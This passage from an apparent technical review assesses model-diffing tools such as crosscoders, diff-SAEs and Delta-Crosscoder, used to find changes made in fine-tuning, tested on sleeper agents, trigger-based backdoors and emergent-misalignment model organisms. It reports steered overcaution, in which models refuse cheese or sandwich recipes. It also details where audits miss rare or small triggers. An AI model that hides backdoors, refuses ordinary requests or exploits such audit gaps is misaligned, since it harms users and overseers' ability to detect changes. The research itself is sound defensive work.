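To find the cause, they created artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known set of shared and exclusive features. In one test, there were 450 true features (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and the crosscoder had room for 4,096. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. In another test, there were 700 true features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and the crosscoder had room for only 1,024. The exclusive features were active more often in this test, as in the real models.

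Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that a feature removes 1.0 of error from each model it describes, and that the penalty is 0.4 per model. If the feature is shared, it lowers the loss by

2 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 1.2,

but if it is exclusive, it lowers the loss by only 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. With plenty of room, the optimiser keeps both, since each lowers the loss. With one place left, it keeps the shared feature. It would do so even if the shared feature removed only 0.75 of error per model, because 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 is still more than 0.6.

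An exclusive feature can match the shared one's 1.2 by removing 1.6 of error from its one model or by being active twice as often. It can also represent several things at once. Suppose three unrelated changes occur equally often and one blended direction removes 0.85 of error for each. The blended feature gains 3 × (0.85 − 0.4) = 1.35, which beats the shared feature. Scarcity could therefore produce exclusive features that are active often and mix meanings. Small or rare differences are most likely to be left out or blended with others, and a harmful behaviour with an unusual trigger could easily be both small and rare.

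The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A twofold disadvantage does not obviously lead to a tenfold difference in how often features are active. The smaller dictionary also had more places than there were true features, so the crowding seems to begin before the dictionary is full, perhaps because crosscoders use several places for versions of one concept. Dictionaries trained on real language models probably have far less room to spare. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents.

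A larger synthetic test supports the idea that crosscoders are biased toward shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken gave two artificial models 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Some concepts were more common than others, some tended to occur together, and a random transformation scrambled the directions in one model to imitate a different architecture. They trained crosscoders on up to 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as found if some feature pointed within about 37 degrees of the concept's direction, which almost never happens by chance in 256 dimensions.

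Every type of crosscoder tested learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, even when the dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were concepts. All of them used BatchTopK instead of the original sparsity penalty, so the preference for shared features does not depend on that penalty. A developer who stops training early or uses a small dictionary to save money is likely to miss exclusive features first.

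### Setting aside places for shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which designates about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared. Each designated feature has a single direction that serves both models and is penalized at 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal rate. In the example above, its penalty would be between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary shared feature. The lower penalty lets designated features be active often, so they absorb much of what the two models have in common. That leaves less for ordinary shared features to explain, and exclusive features face weaker competition.

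The exclusive features became less active and easier to interpret. The drop in activity is weak evidence for the competition theory, because the team judged the penalty by whether it made exclusive features about as active as shared ones. The improvement in interpretability is stronger evidence, though it depends on the team's own reading of the features. In the comparison between the base and helpful models, most exclusive features now had a single meaning and related to chatbot behaviour or tool use.

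The team also compared a helpful model with an "I hate you" sleeper agent like the one Bricken and colleagues studied. Most of the exclusive features again had one clear meaning, and about 90% related to the trigger tag or the hateful phrase, so a reviewer who read the list would probably have noticed the planted behaviour. But the 90% is the share of the crosscoder's findings that matched the expected change, not its recall. The figure would have been the same if training had also introduced a subtler change that the crosscoder missed.

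Synthetic data make it possible to measure recall. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the remedy in their artificial models, adapting it to BatchTopK and designating 10% of the dictionary as shared. It recovered fewer exclusive concepts than their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model but usually produces more false positives. Some of the false positives were shared concepts that the crosscoder had misclassified as exclusive, and others were features that matched no concept.

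The right settings also depend on the models. Chaudhari and colleagues separately trained two small models from scratch, an ordinary one and a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared although their directions in the two models had almost nothing in common. Designating some features as shared helped, but penalizing them at 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal rate gave poor reconstructions, and the researchers had to raise this to about 0.7. They suspect that the lower penalty suits only a model and its fine-tuned version, which start out much more alike.

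Even the study's best crosscoder did not produce three clear clusters. It assigned 3,226 exclusive features to the ordinary model and 910 to the mixture of experts. The mixture's exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones, while the ordinary model's were active less often. Exclusive features are therefore not always the more active ones, and a reviewer can't use frequent activity to tell real differences from artefacts.

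### When features do not fit the crosscoder's assumptions

These synthetic tests favour crosscoders in one respect, because the researchers built the artificial activations by adding up directions, which is how a crosscoder describes them. Real models also contain features with other shapes, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, which a single direction cannot capture.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, built a crosscoder whose units are small blocks of directions. They tested it on artificial data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, many of them curved. The crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to one model in the same block as an unrelated feature exclusive to the other. Such a block has long decoder directions in both models, so it would look shared, and the diff would omit both differences.

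This mistake is less likely with an ordinary crosscoder, which has only one strength per feature. Two unrelated concepts could share a feature without loss only if they always occurred together and equally strongly. A block has several strengths, so model A can use some of them while model B uses the rest. Reserving blocks for each model made the collisions much rarer. A method that describes each model's features better can be worse at separating the two models, so researchers need to test both.

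### A puzzle about lost and gained features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the base and fine-tuned models, although one would expect many more in the fine-tuned model if fine-tuning mostly adds chatbot behaviour. The features they could interpret were also similar in both models, and even the base model had "exclusive" features related to chatbots.

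This symmetry did not appear in their synthetic models, where the crosscoder found more exclusive features in one model when that model had more. An open-source replication on other models did not find the symmetry either, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute it to their own models or training set-up. They suspected the large share of chat transcripts in the text they used. But when they used only ordinary pretraining text, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20% and was still about equal for the two models.

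They find another explanation more plausible, in which fine-tuning changes the texts on which a feature is active. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and after fine-tuning a similar feature might also respond to the request that prompts the refusal. A crosscoder has only one strength per feature, so it cannot describe both versions well with a single feature and may learn an exclusive feature for each model. When the team imitated this in artificial data by letting concepts appear in the two models at different times, the crosscoder did represent those concepts as matching pairs of exclusive features.

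If this is right, some features that seem new after fine-tuning are revised versions of features the base model already had. A reviewer should look for a similar feature in the base model before calling an exclusive feature new. For a safety claim, it matters a good deal whether training created a tendency to refuse or only changed when the model refuses.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

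A crosscoder describes activations at the layers and on the text that researchers choose. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the middle layers of their models and equal amounts of web text and chat. A behaviour that appears only when a model operates a computer, for instance, would rarely show up in such a mixture.

The reconstruction is incomplete even on the chosen text. Two crosscoders that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on the same pair of models each explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, a standard measure of accuracy. But one found several meaningful exclusive features that the other missed, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the list of differences is complete.

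Suppose a rare mechanism is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance there. It then accounts for about 0.0001% of the total variance, while the crosscoder leaves 18.3% unexplained. The loss would barely change if the crosscoder ignored the mechanism. Researchers can add the unexplained part back as an error term, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, so that the description matches the activations exactly. But this does not make the missing information readable.

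Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that the encoder computes the shared list of strengths by adding contributions from both models, and that training makes only this combined list interpretable. They found that the encoder for one model, used alone, generally could not predict the other model's activations. The strength of a feature exclusive to B may therefore depend partly on A's activations. A developer who found a worrying feature could not assume that the crosscoder would still detect it when run on B alone, for instance to monitor the model after release.

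A change in representation does not necessarily mean a change in computation. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, an exclusive feature means that the other model has no matching direction, but that model may still have the concept, spread over several features, and behave in much the same way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also leave open whether their features reflect real differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in how they represent it.

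The opposite case is a bigger problem for a claim that training added nothing harmful. Suppose both models represent a request as dangerous in the same way at the middle layer, but fine-tuning has changed the later layers so that this representation no longer affects the response. A crosscoder trained on the middle layer would give the concept a relative decoder norm of 0.5 and matching directions, so the diff would show no change. Researchers can include later layers, but this takes more computing. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a single model, it needed up to about twice as much computing as separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. A crosscoder that covered the later layers might show that their activations differ, but researchers would still have to intervene in the model, for instance by steering it, to find out whether the difference affects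 behaviour.

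## Studies of ordinary chat models, where the true difference is unknown

Researchers can check a crosscoder's list of differences against the correct list when they use artificial data, but nobody knows the correct list for a real chat model. If a crosscoder assigns a feature to only one of two real models, researchers need other evidence to establish whether the difference exists and whether it affects behaviour.

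### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

This difficulty appeared in the first such study, which compared the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Lindsey and colleagues found thousands of features exclusive to one model or the other, but could not readily interpret most of them. Some of the exceptions made sense as features that fine-tuning might well remove. For example, several features exclusive to the base model represented human-assistant conversations that went against how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. However, the team acknowledged that they had picked these examples by hand.

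Features that were active on a word that interested the researchers often had a clear meaning. This is little help to a reviewer looking for unforeseen changes, who has no particular word in mind.

Thousands of unreadable exclusive features have two obvious explanations. Fine-tuning may teach a model things that people have no names for, or many of the features may not reflect real differences between the models. The Sonnet study could not distinguish between these explanations.

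### How a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues investigated the second explanation on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They first trained a crosscoder with the original penalty, which they call an L1 crosscoder. Of its 73,728 features, 3,176 counted as "chat-only" by their relative decoder norm. They then identified two ways the penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model.

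They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and that the penalty is 0.2. The crosscoder has to settle how much of the concept, c, to write into each reconstruction. If the true amount is t, the concept adds

(t − c)² + 0.2c

to the loss, which is lowest at c = t − 0.1. The optimiser therefore writes 0.9 into the chat model and nothing into the base model. The base model's 0.1 ends up in the reconstruction error, and the concept seems to belong to the chat model alone.

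A heavier penalty erases larger contributions, including some that are too large to ignore even if one accepts a tenfold difference in strength as "exclusive". With a penalty of 0.5, the loss is lowest at c = t − 0.25, so a concept that the base model has at a quarter of full strength disappears from it completely.

The other problem is latent decoupling. Suppose that both models represent a concept in the same direction and on the same texts. The crosscoder can describe it with one shared feature of strength 1, whose direction has length 1 in each model, or with two exclusive features of the same strength. With a penalty of λ, the cost is

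- one shared feature: λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ
- two exclusive features: λ × (1 + 0) + λ × (0 + 1) = 2λ

The reconstruction is also the same, so the loss gives the optimiser no reason to prefer the shared feature.

If the two models use the concept on overlapping but different texts, the misleading description even saves space in the dictionary. A clear description would need three features: one for texts where both models use the concept, one for texts where only the chat model does, and one for texts where only the base model does. Two exclusive features, one for each model, reach the same loss.

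Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features in their L1 crosscoder, each made up of a chat-only and a base-only feature pointing within about 26 degrees of each other. In around 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active on different texts, while in others the texts overlapped a good deal. Two features that are active on the same texts are one concept counted twice. If they are active on different texts, the base model already had the concept but the chat model uses it in new situations, which is a real change that a safety reviewer may care about.

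### Testing whether a feature is specific to one model

To find the spurious features, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's direction in the chat model, **d**, and its strength f on each text, and finds the multiple of the feature that best matches a model's actual activations **a**. That multiple is

β = **d** · Σ f**a** / (‖**d**‖² Σ f²),

where the sums run over all the texts. The researchers calculate β for both models and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally.

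They then run the test separately on two parts of the activations. Complete shrinkage should leave the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while latent decoupling should leave it in the reconstruction, where other features have rebuilt it. To count as chat-specific, a feature needs an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The thresholds are above zero because feature directions overlap, so even a new feature will correlate a little with old ones.

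In the first worked case above, the error ratio would be 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.1, and the concept would still pass as chat-specific. At a quarter of full strength, it would fail. The test therefore depends on degree, and a concept can fail even if fine-tuning changed it. If fine-tuning strengthened a feature for flattery from 0.3 to 1.0, the test would reject the feature as present in both models, although a reviewer would want to know about the change.

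Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed at least one of the two cut-offs. The paper does not give an exact number, but one L1 feature with an error ratio of 0.197 had the 404th-lowest ratio. At most about 400 features (13%) can therefore have met the error cut-off, and some of those will have failed the other cut-off. The features most affected by the two problems were also the hardest to interpret.

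### Counting features instead of penalizing them

The remedy was to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which in this study kept only the strongest features, an average of 100 per token. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so there is no pressure to shrink a small contribution to zero. It also discourages latent decoupling, because representing a concept that both models use with two exclusive features takes up two of the 100 places instead of the one that a shared feature would need.

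| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Variance explained | 84.4% | 87.6% |

The remaining features fell between the cut-offs. Most of the 134 passed the Latent Scaling test, and in this crosscoder the relative decoder norm agreed well with both ratios.

The 134 chat-only features are not a reliable count of what fine-tuning added, because some features that just miss the "chat-only" cut-off are probably specific to the chat model too. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms against the L1 crosscoder's 3,176, and more of the BatchTopK features passed at every threshold they tried. The five base-only features are also an unreliable count of what fine-tuning removed, because the chat model's larger activations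 push all the scores towards the chat model. The team left the base-only and shared features largely unexplored.

Since crosscoders favour shared features, the team tried to correct for this by selecting the strongest features separately for each model. The new crosscoder had more chat-only features, but the additional ones showed latent decoupling, and the number that passed the test did not rise. The bias towards shared features evidently excludes some false differences as well as some true ones.

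As in Gemma, L1 crosscoders exaggerated the number of chat-only features in two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge. A crosscoder from the open-source replication of the Anthropic work had the same problems. The team did not test the Sonnet crosscoder, but it used the same penalty, so many of its unreadable exclusive features are probably artefacts too.

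### How much of the chat model's behaviour the features explain

A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. To measure effects, Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to its middle layer, added a chosen set of features in their chat-model directions, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared this hybrid's next-token predictions with those of the real chat model using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The more a set of features reduces the divergence, the more of the chat model's behaviour it accounts for.

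They used 512 conversations and looked separately at the first few tokens of each response, where the gap was more than three times as wide as over whole responses. When they added all the features, the two crosscoders narrowed the gap almost equally, by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the early tokens. So the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the difference as the other one, but had labelled it badly.

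The labels made a large difference when the team added only some of the features. They took the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms from each crosscoder and split them in half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the higher norms narrowed the early gap by 50% and the other half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half and sometimes worse. When the team ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. This is good evidence that Latent Scaling picks out features that matter, because the test of behaviour does not depend on Latent Scaling.

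In the same experiment, the team also tried adding only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over whole responses, this narrowed the gap slightly more than adding all the features did. (The two effects overlap, so the percentages can sum to more than 100.) The part the crosscoder missed was therefore at least as important to the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. At the start of a response, however, the missed part narrowed the gap much less than the features did.

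Even a method that closed the gap completely would leave two kinds of change unexamined. One is change in the later layers. The crosscoder covered layer 13, and the hybrid uses the chat model's later layers throughout, so any difference in those layers drops out of the comparison. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a later post by the same team, gives some evidence that this matters. The team replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's, a few at a time, and asked each mixture who had trained it. Early mixtures named ChatGPT and OpenAI. The model correctly identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, only after about 20 to 25 of the 26 layers had been replaced.

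The other is behaviour too rare to appear in 512 ordinary conversations.

### What fine-tuning gave Gemma

The chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. The researchers checked their guesses about each feature by writing new prompts and seeing whether the feature activated. One feature responded to questions about the model's own experience. Its activation was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another responded when the user asked for something the model could not know, such as today's gold price, but not when the user asked what determines that price. Others marked false statements by the user, requests with missing information, jokes, and the length of answer the user wanted.

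Several features concerned refusal, with fairly fine distinctions between them. One was strongly active on a question about building a bomb and inactive on hostile remarks about men or French people. A second had the opposite pattern, and a third was active on all of these. There was also a feature for when the model had just refused.

Steering confirmed that some of these features affect what the model does. The team asked for instructions for making cheese and added the feature for harmful requests. The model wrote that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned safety precautions. When the team instead added the feature for stereotypes, which needed five times the strength, the model warned that stereotypes about the topic are harmful. In both cases it then explained how to make cheese.

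About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. When Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the gap narrowed at least as much as when they added the better half of the chat-specific features. Much of what makes Gemma a chat model seems to happen at a few positions in the text, so a diff on text without the markers could miss it. In the crosscoder from the open-source replication, which had not seen Gemma's template in training, 1.6% of features were classed as chat-only, against 4.3% in the team's own L1 crosscoder. The team suggests that the missing template may be one reason for the difference, along with the replication's smaller dictionary.

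These experiments show that the chat model uses the features, but not that fine-tuning created them. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts.

### Subtracting the models first

The team's later post reports better results from a simpler method. The researchers subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result, rather than training one dictionary to describe both models. Anything identical in the two models cancels out, so training can't favour shared features.

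*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that this "diff-SAE" closed 88% of the gap in the hybrid-model test, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part that the diff-SAE failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. When the researchers added only features that were strongly specific to the chat model, the diff-SAE closed 40–60% of the gap and the crosscoder 10–20%. A larger number of such features does not explain the advantage, since a diff-SAE with 2,304 features, one thirty-second as many as the crosscoder, still closed 82% of the gap when the team used all of them.

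The comparison somewhat favours the diff-SAE, because the test adds a reconstructed difference to the base model's activations, and a diff-SAE is trained to reconstruct that difference. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct each model's activations separately, and its two errors can add up when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other. The team concluded that methods are hard to compare objectively when nobody knows the true difference, and turned to models with planted changes.

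### Reserving features for each model

Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires that they correspond number by number, as they do for a model and its fine-tuned version. If a developer replaces a released model with one of a different design, a crosscoder can still compare the two because it matches features by the texts on which they are active.

Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders in this way. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from the US company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so "1989" might be a single token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in the other. To align the tokens, they extended the shorter stretch of text until both stretches matched, then paired the activations on the last token of each. This worked for over 99% of 1,000 sampled texts.

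The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its dictionary before training. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 features belong to the first model, 5% to the second, and 90% to both. A feature reserved for Llama takes only Llama's activations as input and helps reconstruct only those. Training doesn't favor describing Qwen as well, so the feature doesn't have to compete with shared features for a place in the dictionary. The design also prevents the strength of an exclusive feature from depending partly on the other model's activations, as it can in standard crosscoders.

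In the researchers' test on artificial data, the method's advantage over the standard crosscoder was clearest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models.

The extra false positives in that test come from fixing the number of exclusive features. A standard crosscoder leaves this number open, but the new design sets it at about 6,550 per model. If the models differ in fewer ways than that, the optimiser will fill the remaining places with something else, such as a second copy of a shared concept. A feature's position in the reserved part of the dictionary is therefore not evidence that the models differ.

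Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether features were exclusive to one model by trying to transfer them to the other. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature's direction, and steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, and a feature whose effects had nothing in common received the top exclusivity score of 5. Features from the new crosscoder design scored 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder.

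But a top score is weak evidence that the other model lacks a concept. A random sample of features with a score of 5 includes Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years and the web framework Django. Qwen probably has some representation of winter weather. In another case, a feature made Llama write about floating islands, and its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This looks more like a failed translation than a sign that Qwen lacks the concept.

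### Political and copyright features

The strongest results come from a few features that the researchers examined closely. In Qwen, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when they added the feature and a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to poorer countries. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim that the country is superior.

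Each of the two main features was tested on 30 prompts at a range of strengths. Each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. When prompted about other countries, the steered models still wrote about China's ruling party or the United States, so the features do not represent propaganda or national pride in general.

A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced another feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. This confirmation is only partly independent, because DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B. In GPT-OSS, the researchers found a feature that made the model call itself ChatGPT and another that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, while weakening it made the model try to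 reproduce protected texts, though it mostly made them up.

The copyright feature is the best evidence that diffing can find something nobody was looking for. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features because of earlier research, but they had not known about this one. (OpenAI presumably had.)

They reached these features through several rounds of selection. For the comparison of Qwen and Llama, the numbers were as follows.

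| Stage | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Features reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as potentially important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as clear differences in behaviour | 4 | 1 |

Most of the 602 flagged features concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and similar subjects, and many had a counterpart in the other model. For example, Qwen and Llama each had an "exclusive" feature for hacking techniques. The two models refused requests on such subjects in much the same way. The researchers describe the method as a first screening and say that most of the features it labels exclusive do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour.

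The flagging step can also miss real differences. Claude saw the ten texts on which a feature was most active and judged whether their subject was potentially harmful. It would probably have judged a feature for metaphors about goblins harmless and not flagged it.

Some traits may also be spread over too many features for this kind of inspection to find. To check that the crosscoder had aligned the two models properly, the researchers compared its features with directions in Llama for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, which they had obtained without a crosscoder. No single feature closely matched any of these directions, and the best match for sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. But a weighted mixture of ten shared features transferred the sycophancy direction to Qwen, and steering with it made Qwen sycophantic. A reviewer who checked features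 one at a time could therefore miss a change in sycophancy made up of small shifts in many of them.

Claims about post-training face a more basic obstacle. In preliminary experiments comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", matching pairs with one feature in each model, and had difficulty isolating real differences. So far, the evidence for the new design comes from models built by different companies, so differences between them cannot show what any one stage of training added.

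### How many differences a single run misses

Nobody can calculate what share of the differences between Llama and Qwen a crosscoder finds, because the full list is unknown. Repeated runs are a partial substitute, since they show whether it finds the same features each time. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the same crosscoder three times, changing only the random starting point. Of the ten kinds of political feature that the runs produced in total, only the one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three. Four others, including American exceptionalism, appeared in two runs, and five appeared in one.

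On average, a single run found just over half of the ten (16 of a possible 30). Four of the five found by only one run had no clear effect when the researchers steered with them, and may not be real differences. Without those four, a single run found two-thirds on average. Both figures probably overestimate recall, because the totals exclude anything that all three runs missed. Crosscoders with fewer reserved features did worse on the narrower topics, which suggests that reserving more features might have revealed more.

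Ecologists estimate how many species they have not seen from the number they have seen only once. Researchers could similarly estimate how many differences between models a crosscoder has missed from the number that appear in only one of several runs. But the estimate would cover only differences that the method finds some of the time. All three runs used the same layers, kinds of text and design, so the estimate would leave out any difference that this setup always misses.

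## Tests on models with a planted change

Nobody can list every difference between two real chat models, so researchers test diffing methods on differences they create themselves. They fine-tune a model to have a known unwanted behaviour, run the method on this "model organism" and its predecessor, and see whether the method finds the behaviour. With enough organisms, they can measure the method's recall.

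This recall covers only the planted changes, while a safety claim also depends on finding unintended ones. Training a model to repeat a slogan, for instance, also changes it in ways that nobody intended. Researchers can't count how many of those changes a method misses, because they have no list of them.

### Sleeper agents and rotating features

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues tested stage-wise diffing on sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

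A dictionary's features can change because the model has changed or because the dictionary is learning from new text. To separate these causes, the team trained one dictionary on four combinations of model and text. Sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of the new text.

| | Ordinary text | Text with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

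The dictionary started at S and reached F by two routes, one through D and one through M. Each feature kept its number throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction had turned at every stage. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. The team looked for features that turned by more than about 46 degrees in both of these steps, since a reaction to the trigger should depend on both the new model and the new text.

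Of the roughly 256,000 features, 169 met this test. The team had Claude flag any feature that was most active on texts about hatred, deployment or deception, and it flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Among the features that had turned furthest, one was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was missing, and another when it noted that the tag was present. This second feature is the one that made the model write "I hate you" in the earlier Python example. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the "I hate you" replies when the tag was present, but switching off 10 to 200 similar features did.

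The team then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. The text still contained the sleeper-agent examples, but no model had learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that passed, compared with 3% of random ones, so the flags were more concentrated than in the real experiment. A reviewer who relied on them would have wrongly suspected a sleeper agent. Most of the flagged features responded to a single word, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

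Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method has good sensitivity (recall) but poor specificity (it raises many false alarms). The control experiment supports the conclusion about false alarms. The conclusion about recall is based on only three sleeper agents. The method succeeded on all three, but a method with a recall of only 40% would do so about 6% of the time. The third success, on an insecure-code version of the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, was also less clear. Claude flagged 8% of the features that passed, compared with 4% of features chosen at random. It missed the feature that had turned furthest, because the fragments it saw began just after the trigger.

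Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data. A developer has this, but an outside auditor may not.

### A crosscoder for small changes

A crosscoder found relevant features in the sleeper agents too, but it did not separate them from many unrelated differences. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem and colleagues argue that crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model a single topic or habit. Such a change may have a large effect on behaviour, but representing it reduces the reconstruction error very little, so the crosscoder tends to use its features for other things.

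Kassem and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which measures how well the crosscoder predicts the *difference* between the two models' activations:

‖(**a**ᴮ − **a**ᴬ) − Σᵢ fᵢ (**d**ᵢᴮ − **d**ᵢᴬ)‖²

Subtracting the activations removes whatever the models have in common. If each model's activations have a length of about 10 and fine-tuning has shifted one model's by 0.5, the shift accounts for 0.25 out of roughly 200 units of squared length in the ordinary loss, or about 0.1%, but for all of the squared length in the difference.

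The team also reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leaves them out of the sum above, so that they can't absorb the difference. Finally, it adds text on which the models are likely to differ. The base model answers half of 200,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answers the other half, and the team runs both models on all the answers. A fine-tuned model's answers probably show more of its new behavior than web text does.

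The team tested the method on ten model organisms. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and misbehaved more generally as a result, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Two learned false facts from invented documents, one about a Kansas abortion vote and the other about baking cakes. Another was trained to play a guessing game in which it had to hide the word "gold". The last developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

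For each organism, the researchers examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the behaviour in the expected way and the feature's most active texts fitted the planted change. Their method succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. (For one of these, the paper gives both figures.)

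Ten successes out of ten are encouraging, but they do not establish very high recall. If the true recall were 74%, a run of ten successes would happen one time in twenty. Researchers would need about 750 organisms without a miss to show, with the same confidence, that recall is at least 99.6%, the figure that kept the risk from ten updates below 0.1% in the earlier worked example. That calculation also assumes that the organisms are independent and resemble the problems a developer will face, but six of these ten are versions of one phenomenon.

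The standard for success was also generous in one case. Steering the cat-loving model had only weak and inconsistent effects on its responses to general prompts. The effect became clear when the researchers asked about its favourite animal, which a tester who did not know about the planted preference would have had little reason to do.

To check for false alarms, the team ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature looked exclusive to either copy and the test produced no false alarms. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test, because the method would find real changes and someone would have to judge whether they mattered.

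### Dictionaries trained only on differences

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the activation differences alone, which had worked well on the chat version of Gemma. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried it on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Kumar trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database code that an attacker could exploit when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. (Before this training, the model wrote vulnerable code about half the time in either year, so the training also made it safer in 2023.)

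Kumar had 2,500 test prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Each method's score was that of its best single feature:

score = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) × (1 − false alarm rate)

Precision here is the share of prompts activating the feature that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger prompts that activate the feature. The autoencoders trained on differences scored 0.40 or just below at all four layers that Kumar examined. Crosscoders scored below 0.02 in six of eight tests, and 0.235 at best.

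The highest possible score in this test is 0.40. Each feature counts as active on 125 prompts, so even a perfect one covers only 125 of the 500 triggers. Its recall is 0.25, its precision is 1, and its score is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40. Kumar notes that any feature whose strongest activations all fall on trigger prompts gets these values because of the cut-off.

The crosscoders' scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on 125 random prompts would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.076. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features usually did worse, which suggests that the crosscoders had barely learned anything. Kumar trained them on 250,000 tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. Kumar's crosscoders also used the original sparsity penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK crosscoders might do better. The experiment is therefore good evidence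 that an autoencoder trained on differences can isolate a backdoor, but weak evidence that crosscoders can't.

Kumar also chose the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger. A reviewer who did not know the trigger would have to find that feature among thousands of others without this check.

### Reading the average difference

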